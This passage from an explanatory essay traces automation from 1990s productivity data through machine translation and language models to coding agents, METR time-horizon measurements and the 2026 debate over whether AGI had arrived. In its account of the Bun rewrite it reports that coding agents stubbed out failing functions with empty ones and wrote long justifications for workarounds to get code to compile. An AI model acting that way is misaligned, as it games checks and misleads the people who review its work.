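The gains appeared in American data in the second half of the 1990s. Productivity growth rose to nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, enough to double output per hour in about 24 years, compared with 47 at the earlier rate. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two thirds of the initial speed-up to the production and use of information technology. The economist Robert Gordon objected that most of the improvement was in making computers and other durable goods, with little in the industries that used them. Later data, however, showed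 large gains in retail and wholesale trade.

The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that retail banks had invested heavily in information technology in the late 1990s but that their productivity growth had not accelerated. There is little evidence yet on whether AI will do better. *From Clerks to Agentic AI* (Yu and Li, 2026) found no clear link between how much financial firms wrote about AI in their annual filings and their labour costs per employee, but its AI sample had only five firms.

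The computer age appeared in the national productivity statistics some 47 years after the Manchester Baby ran its first program, but the faster growth lasted only about nine years. After 2004, productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 percent a year, although computers kept improving and phones put them in nearly everyone's pocket.

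## Translation: from written rules to systems that learn from text

ERMA and the spreadsheet automated work whose rules people could write down. People still had to read handwritten amounts, because nobody had rules for that. Translators also choose words mostly without rules that anyone could write down, but researchers began by trying to write them. Machines could compete with professional translators only after some seventy years and a complete change of method.

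### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. One of the translations read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The demonstration made the front page of the *New York Times*. Hutchins reconstructs how it worked in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

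Georgetown University and IBM built the system together. Its dictionary had 250 entries (words, stems and endings), and its grammar had six rules. Each entry had code numbers. One code selected the rule to apply, and the codes on neighbouring entries determined the result, such as swapping two words, leaving one out or choosing between two translations.

For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its entry listed both meanings and the code 121, an instruction to check the next entry. If that entry carried the code 221, the program chose "coal", and if it carried 222, "angle". In a sentence about the angle of an arc, the next entry was the ending *-a*, which carried 222, so the program printed "angle" without any information about coal or geometry.

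Before anyone programmed the rules, the team tested them on people in Washington who knew no Russian. These people looked up cards and followed the instructions, much as Prony's workers had produced logarithms without knowing what a logarithm was.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that electronic translation in important fields might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years", and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. But the team had chosen the sentences first and then put only the words they needed into the dictionary. It listed whole verb forms to avoid the difficulties of Russian verbs. The demonstration fairly tested whether a computer could follow rules about language, but not whether those rules would work on sentences the team hadn't seen.

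### Why the rules ran out

The *New York Herald Tribune* predicted that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework." Hutchins suspects the journalist made this prediction himself. The sentence's double meanings are in English, so they cause trouble for a machine translating from English.

To translate the sentence into Spanish, the machine has to choose between two words for "apron": *delantal*, which a cook wears, and *plataforma*, the paved area where aircraft park. A programmer could write a rule that chooses *plataforma* whenever "plane" appears in the same sentence. That works here, but it fails on "She took off her apron and boarded the plane." The programmer could add an exception for aprons that somebody takes off, but "The mechanic wiped his hands on his apron as the plane taxied in" would need another. A person can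 understand these sentences because she knows that aircraft park on pavement and that people wipe their hands on cloth. A rule-writer would have to supply those facts and an enormous number of others.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 as the first researcher in machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child looking for his toy box. No nearby word shows that "pen" means a playpen, but readers work it out because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need an encyclopedia of everything people know to translate such sentences correctly.

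Polanyi summed up a related difficulty by saying that people know more than they can tell. His example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was that people can pick out a face they know from a thousand others but can't explain how they do it. Autor later named the obstacle this creates for automation "Polanyi's paradox". It makes written rules fail in translation, because a translator can hear that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing a rule that it breaks. Written rules fail on Bar-Hillel's example for a slightly different reason. Anyone can state that a toy box is bigger than a pen, but nobody can list all such facts in advance.

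### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the agencies funding machine translation research, including the CIA and the Department of Defense, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon.

The committee printed the output of four systems for one Russian article on space biology. One system translated "guinea pigs" literally as "maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". A third often printed every possible translation and left the choice to the reader, so that a list of seeds included "onion/bow". The committee pointed out that, after ten years of work, these passages were harder to read than the 1954 sentences. Unlike those sentences, the article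 had not been selected for the programs.

A study the committee cited tested how well people understood machine translations of Russian documents, both uncorrected and corrected by a person. The table compares their results with those of people who read a human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
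| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation didn't save money either. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for corrected machine translation and $33 for contract translators, while a government service using freelancers charged $16 per thousand English words. There was also little to save. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, and had spent about $20 million on machine translation research in ten years. The country also had more translators than work for them.

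Computers helped more when they took over only the search for words. At a West German military agency, translators underlined the technical terms they didn't know in a text, and a computer printed a glossary of them. Translators took 66 percent longer on average with ordinary reference books than with the glossary, and they made a third fewer errors when they had the glossary. Only four translators took part, but the result makes sense, because looking up a term is a routine task.

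Pangeanic, a translation company, says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had been cutting their spending for four or five years, so the committee probably hastened a decline already under way. The committee also recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. One expert it consulted, Victor Yngve of MIT, wrote that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only once they could "understand" the text.

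### Counting what translators had done

In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, instead of writing rules. Human translators had already chosen the right word millions of times in those pages. The program estimated from the paired texts how likely each translation was.

Two pairs show how the program can do this without a dictionary: "la casa" with "the house", and "la flor" with "the flower". The program starts by treating every word match within a pair as equally likely. Since "la" occurs with "the" twice and with "house" and "flower" once each, it first estimates that "la" means "the" with probability one half, and "house" or "flower" with probability one quarter each. For "casa", it gives "the" and "house" a probability of one half each.

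The program then counts again using these estimates. In the first pair, "house" is now twice as likely to come from "casa" as from "la", so "casa" gets two thirds of the credit. After this second count, the probability that "la" means "the" rises to 60 percent and the probability that "casa" means "house" to 57 percent. Further rounds bring both probabilities close to 100 percent.

A second set of counts, from Spanish text alone, measures how likely a Spanish sentence $s$ is in the first place. To translate an English sentence $e$, the program looks for the Spanish sentence that makes this product largest:

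$$P(s) \times P(e \mid s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that translators rendered *delantal* as "apron" 90 percent of the time and *plataforma*, which usually means "platform", as "apron" only 5 percent of the time. On that evidence alone, the program would choose *delantal*. But suppose Spanish writers also mention a plane on a *plataforma* 200 times for every time they mention one on a *delantal*. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.05 × 200 = 10 for *plataforma* and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for *delantal*, so the program chooses *plataforma*. The counts reflect the fact that planes park on pavement, so nobody had to enter it as a rule.

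Google Translate launched in 2006 with this method. Adding a language required paired text instead of linguists to write its grammar, so the system was far easier to extend than the Georgetown one. Its main weakness was that the counts covered only short runs of words, typically up to about five. If "plane" came ten words before "apron", it had no influence on how "apron" was translated.

### Neural translation and attention

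Neural networks removed that limit. They turn each word into a list of numbers and pass the lists through many layers of arithmetic. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with a human translation and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google used one network to turn an English sentence into a single list of numbers and another to produce the French from that list. The list had the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty, which made long sentences difficult. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio soon found a solution, which they called attention. Their network keeps a separate list $v_i$ for each word of the original. Before it produces each new word, it gives every original word a score $s_i$ for relevance,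 converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to take a weighted average $c$ of the lists:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Suppose that when the network reaches "apron", "taxied" and "plane" each score 2 and "housework" scores 0, and ignore the other words. The shares are 47, 47 and 6 percent. The average therefore comes almost entirely from "taxied" and "plane", which favours *plataforma*. The distance between the words doesn't matter. The scores come from weights adjusted in training, so no person sets them. Real networks calculate many such averages at once, and the shares are seldom this easy to interpret.

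Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In its own test on simple, isolated sentences, it reported 60 percent fewer errors than with its statistical system. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, built the transformer, a network based almost entirely on attention, and tested it mainly on translation. Large language models still use versions of this design.

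### How one system came to do many tasks

These neural systems could only translate. A large language model trains on a more general task, predicting the next word of any text it receives. After each prediction, training applies a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

Suppose a web page for language students contains this line: "The plane is on the apron" is in Spanish "El avión está en la plataforma". A model that gives the last word a probability of 1 percent gets a penalty of 4.6, and one that gives it 90 percent gets 0.1. The model can't reliably reduce its penalty on lines like this without getting better at translation. Similarly, being able to summarise helps it predict the end of an article that closes with a summary, and knowing the answers helps it predict a quiz page.

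In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could summarize and translate text without being trained specifically for either task, though it did both badly. Alec Radford and colleagues prompted it for a summary by adding "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after a news article. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse than those made by replacing each word separately.

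GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used much the same method with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. To get a translation, the researchers typed in some sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence, without adjusting the model's weights for the task. The table compares its BLEU scores with those of the best specialised systems they listed. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

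| Direction | GPT-3, shown examples | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 |

The difference between directions probably comes from the training text, which was about 93 percent English. The same model answered 71 percent of the questions in a trivia test without looking anything up, slightly more than the best comparable system trained for that task. The new method was weakest at work for which people could write rules, such as arithmetic. The model added two-digit numbers without a mistake but got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right, though a 1909 adding machine could do such sums easily.

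Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that the training text of PaLM, another large language model, happened to contain more than 30 million translated pairs. Removing them made its translations worse, although the effect was smaller for larger models. Language models therefore learned translation from human translators, as the IBM program had, although nobody had to collect the pairs, label them or make translation the goal.

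This changed what it takes to give a machine a new task. A stored-program computer needs somebody to write out the procedure, whereas GPT-3 needed a description or a few examples. Later training made models better at following plain instructions. Since 2020, a single system has been able to move between tasks without being rebuilt, though not always reliably, and GPT-3 was often wrong.

Polanyi's observation still holds, since neither translators nor OpenAI's engineers can state the rules the model follows, but it has limited programming more than automation. Georgetown's linguists could fix a mistake by correcting the faulty rule, whereas an engineer now has to retrain the model or change its instructions. The model's abilities also depend on how much people have written, which puts many languages at a serious disadvantage.

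### How the translations compare with professionals' work

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known annual machine translation contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers deliberately picked difficult texts for the 2025 contest. Professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it without relying on a reference translation. The organisers then grouped translations whose scores were too close to separate.

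Professional human translations were in the top group for six of fifteen language pairs, so in the other nine at least one system scored clearly higher than the professional translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs.

This does not show that machines translate better than people. Different agencies supplied the human translations, and their quality probably varied. The Serbian translation came in the fourth group and the Russian one in the third, perhaps because those agencies did poor work. The texts were news articles, social media posts, transcribed speech and fiction, where a mistake does much less harm than in a contract or a drug leaflet.

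Scoring is also unreliable. Automatic metrics ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it much lower. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human judges disagree so much that, on some tasks, a language model agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. Small gaps at the top of the ranking therefore mean little. The next contest should provide better evidence, since WMT (2026) plans to have people compare all the systems directly.

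Some gaps are too large to attribute to the judges. For Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers, the professional translation was alone in the top group, 20 points ahead of Gemini. Scarce text can't be the whole explanation, because the professional translation was also alone in the top group for Japanese. The organisers didn't use automatic scores to check the human translations for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, or Bhojpuri, which some 50 million people speak in India and Nepal, because nobody has shown that the scores work in those languages. This makes errors hardest to detect in some of the languages where one would expect the most.

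General models have also overtaken commercial products built only for translation. Dranch (2025) reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. Dranch works for a translation technology company and helped run the contest. Specialising still has some value, though. Most entrants adapted an existing language model, and Algharb, a fairly small adapted model, ranked first in English-to-Chinese translation.

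Gemini cost the organisers $251 for the whole test, which was roughly 1.2 million words counting every language pair. That is about 20 cents per thousand words. In the 1960s the American government service that used freelancers charged $16 per thousand, in dollars worth about ten times as much as today's. The comparison leaves out the cost of having someone check the result.

### What happened to translators

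Feigenbaum and Gross could compare towns that had dial telephones with towns that didn't. Translation software arrived everywhere at once, so *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) instead compares parts of the United States that took up Google Translate to very different degrees after its mobile app appeared in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The underlying study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 local labour markets.

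Places with many immigrants may use the app more and also hire more translators, which would hide some of the damage. A town in decline might have the opposite problem. The economists also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects translators' jobs only by changing how much people use the app, and found the same negative relationship. This method depends on the assumption that the variable has no other influence on those jobs, which nobody can test directly.

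According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a slight rise in the use of Google Translate went with 0.71 percent lower growth in translators' jobs, and the total effect was about 28,000 fewer positions. That is a large number given that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only about 78,000 interpreters and translators in the United States in 2023. Most of the loss was in jobs that employers never created, not in dismissals. The economists also found less demand for foreign-language skills in general, which affects far more workers.

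The local comparison may understate the effect. A telephone operator had to be in the city she served, but a translator in Ohio can work for a client in Texas. If the client switches to software, Ohio loses the work even though the software is used in Texas. The official figures also combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech and are less threatened by a text app. The study starts in 2010, so much of the effect it measures comes from the older, worse statistical system, which makes it a poor guide to how many jobs language models will replace.

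Some earlier evidence was more reassuring. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, said in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements. The apps could still have slowed its growth, and the data end before large language models came into general use.

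The Financial Times column *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds a similar break in the trend. Around 2010, growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped, and their pay began to fall relative to the average. Their numbers have since dropped. These trends lack a comparison group, but they fit the Oxford study.

Much of the remaining work is correcting what the machine produces. In an experiment the ALPAC committee commissioned in the 1960s, correcting machine output took translators as long as translating from scratch, but they said they would do it for less money per word.

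## Programming: what AI systems have taken over since 2021

Earlier automation created a great deal of programming work. Prony's planners, Bolle's supervisors and the first users of stored-program computers all had to turn a problem into steps that a clerk or a machine could follow. Since 2021 language models have taken over a growing part of that work too. Programmers now spend more time checking machine drafts, as translators do, but unlike translators they can run the draft to see whether it works.

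### From finishing a line to finishing a task

In June 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot. It used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on large amounts of public code. Copilot suggested how a line or function might continue, and the programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion. For example, if a programmer typed the name of a function for totalling a ledger column, Copilot would suggest the code to add up the figures. Copilot did not run the code, so the programmer had to catch errors such as a total that left out the last row.

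A coding agent puts the same type of model inside a program that can open files, change them and run commands. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for delivery, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches and reads the code, finds two files that add the charge, and removes the charge from one of them. Then it runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that compare actual results with expected ones. One test fails because orders from a second warehouse got their delivery charge only from the file the agent edited. The program adds the error message to the text from which the model predicts its next action. The agent changes the edited file so that it skips the charge only if the other file has already added it, runs the tests again and stops when they pass.

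This loop makes an unreliable model much more useful if the tests are good. Suppose each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right and the tests catch every mistake. The chance that at least one of three attempts is right is

$$1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$$

In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that misinterprets a problem once is likely to do so again. Without tests, the agent cannot detect a failed attempt and retry, so the chance of success stays at 60 percent.

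Automatic checks also help in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a procedure adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

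### Eleven days in May

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, using a language called Zig. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun into another language, Rust, in eleven days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he used and bought Bun in December 2025.

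Sumner wanted to change languages because of memory errors. In Zig, programmers have to release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they release a piece too early or twice, the program can crash. Rust prevents most of these mistakes, either by releasing memory automatically or by preventing the code from compiling into a form the computer can run.

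Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it and could not fix bugs or add features in the meantime. He tried a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 instead, expecting it to fail.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory. Sumner read the results and tested the process on three files before running it on all of them.

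For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code without the first agent's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's own tests. Two days after the first full run of the tests, test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

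Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Two minutes into the full translation, agents were interfering with one another's work because they shared one copy of the files and some ran commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. He banned those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Before making the new code part of the main version, he checked that the tests had actually run and tried the program himself.

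The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. These conditions were unusually favourable, since few programming projects start with either a complete specification or so many tests.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list while checking a result. In Zig that check runs in every version of the program, but the Rust code left it out of the version users received. The file never reached the list, which broke a feature for updating web pages during development.

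Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5 percent faster. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalled in his reply, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), that the young Sumner took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, and that the result was mediocre engineering. If that is fair, some of the 128 bugs may come from how Bun was written more than from the language it was written in.

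Willison (2026) provides some independent confirmation that the port works. He found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses Bun. However, Bun had released the Rust version only for early testing at the time. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also reports that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when Gergely met Sumner, so other programmers could not easily have repeated the experiment then.

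At list prices, the port cost about $165,000 in computing. Three engineers working for a year, at an assumed $250,000 each, would have cost $750,000, or about four and a half times as much. But Sumner says he would not have done the port without the agents, so they did not replace anyone on this job. The Census Office likewise used Hollerith's machines to produce tables that it would not have paid clerks to compile.

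### Measuring the length of a task

The best-known general measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person.

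Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths. It completes nine of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, eight of those that take 30 minutes, five that take two hours and two that take eight hours. Its time horizon is two hours. Real results are less tidy, so METR fits a curve to them. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

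$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at two hours and $b$ at 1, the curve gives 89, 80, 50 and 20 percent for the four lengths, which matches the example.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

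METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The table gives the horizons of some leading models, with METR's confidence intervals in the last column.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
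| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), a January update. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, so the later of those five are probably somewhat high. The choice of tasks affects the estimates more. When METR replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, and the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. But the growth since GPT-4 is too large for changes of this size to put it in doubt.

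METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the set contains too few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and people had done just five of those, so the times for the rest are estimates. Suppose for simplicity that all 31 take exactly eight hours and that $b$ is still 1 in the curve above. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete about 21 of them, and one with a horizon of 32 hours about 25. A few lucky runs or bad time estimates could also produce that four-task difference.

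### A working week on one scale, two hours on another

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are approximate because Faisal was repeating an account in The Information.

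The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that agents' time horizon on real work is much shorter than a working week. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October figures gives a time horizon of a little over two hours.

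The average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

From company data like these, Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work. He adds that the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

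Naam is right that the chart is a poor guide to ordinary work, and METR had warned against using it as one. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real work often requires knowing a particular codebase or what a colleague meant. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, so an employee who knew the code might do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

It is less clear that progress on real work is slow. OpenAI's researchers may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the agents were improving quickly. The estimated task times are also uncertain. Even on OpenAI's figures, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

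### From code to releases to users

Google reports that AI writes 75 percent of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI and measured these shares themselves.

AI's share of the code also doesn't show how much code is written in total. Suppose a firm's programmers used to write 100 lines a day and AI now writes 80 percent of the firm's code. The firm could be producing 500 lines a day, with programmers still writing 100, or it could still be producing 100, with programmers writing 20. More code does not necessarily benefit users, either. The port added just over a million lines to Bun, nearly all from agents, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to the new version.

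He and colleagues (2026) counted pull requests, the changes programmers submit for review before merging, at one company and found that the number reached 2.09 times the baseline. This measures a total instead of a share, but pull requests vary in size, and a programmer with an agent may submit two small changes where they would once have submitted a larger one. The figures may also reflect that company's own habits.

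Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent and software releases by 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Measuring more than one stage between writing code and reaching users can show where the gains shrink, which counting only code or pull requests cannot.

The gap between code and releases is about what one would expect if programming is only part of the work. The formula for the bookkeeper's adding machine gives a rough idea of the size of that part. If a firm produces 30 percent more releases with the same staff, each release takes 23 percent less work. Treat the 180 percent rise in activity as coding that is 2.8 times as fast. If coding took up a share $s$ of the work on each release, then

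$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{2.8}\right) = 0.23, \qquad s \approx 0.36$$

On this calculation, coding was about a third of the work. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fixing what breaks. Even if coding were instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56 percent. The calculation is crude because it treats more activity as faster work and uses the top of the range, 180 percent. A smaller rise in activity would imply a larger share for coding.

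The gap between releases and downloads has more to do with demand. A new version of a program may go to the people who already use the old one, and a new program has to compete for users' limited time. Cash machines raised the demand for tellers because banks wanted more branches, and agents will do the same for programmers only if people want more software. Download counts also leave out a lot of software that may be valuable, such as a tool that a hospital writes for its own pharmacy. Some of the benefit may take time to appear, as it did for office computers.

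Programmers' own estimates of how much time AI tools save them are unreliable. In a trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The developers took 19 percent longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

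Such trials have also become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure of time per task. Suppose a developer has four tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With four agents running in parallel, each task might take 90 minutes, or 50 percent longer, but the developer would finish all four in 90 minutes instead of four hours.

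### What programmers still do

An agent that succeeds half the time leaves someone to find out which half. Suppose a programmer would need $t$ hours to do a task, an agent completes it with probability $p$, and checking the result takes $c$ hours. If the agent fails, the programmer does the task from scratch. Using the agent takes the programmer $c + (1-p)t$ hours on average, which is less than $t$ only if

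$$c < p\,t$$

If an agent succeeds half the time on a two-hour task, checking its work has to take less than an hour for the agent to save time. Good tests make that easy. Without them, a programmer may have to understand the code almost as well as if she had written it, and the agent saves little. The translators who corrected machine output for the ALPAC committee had the same problem.

Agents can do some of the checking, as they did for Bun, but people then have to check the agents' work. To review the port, Sumner confirmed that the agents were catching real differences between the old and new code, and he also compared the two himself.

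Supervising agents has become a large part of the job at OpenAI. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) found that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays less. An ordinary software firm would pay much closer to the list price, so for now it has reason to use agents more sparingly.

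People also still choose the work. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models, although agents helped to carry them out and one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. The staff thought they were better than the agents at deciding which ideas to pursue and at judging the quality of code, though one researcher was not at all sure that he would remain the better judge of ideas for long. Programmers usually acquire these skills by writing code, so young programmers may struggle to acquire them if agents do most of the writing.

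## The September 2026 claim that general intelligence had arrived

A coding agent is a general language model with software tools, and the companies that sell such agents always meant them to do more than coding. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said could also draft a tax return and lay out a circuit board. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words quoted in that title.

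OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

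Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," and added that 400,000 more of his company's processors would soon come online. It was his second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Also on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (TNW, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

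The most quoted evidence for the claim was Astra's recent near-perfect score on a test run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### What would count

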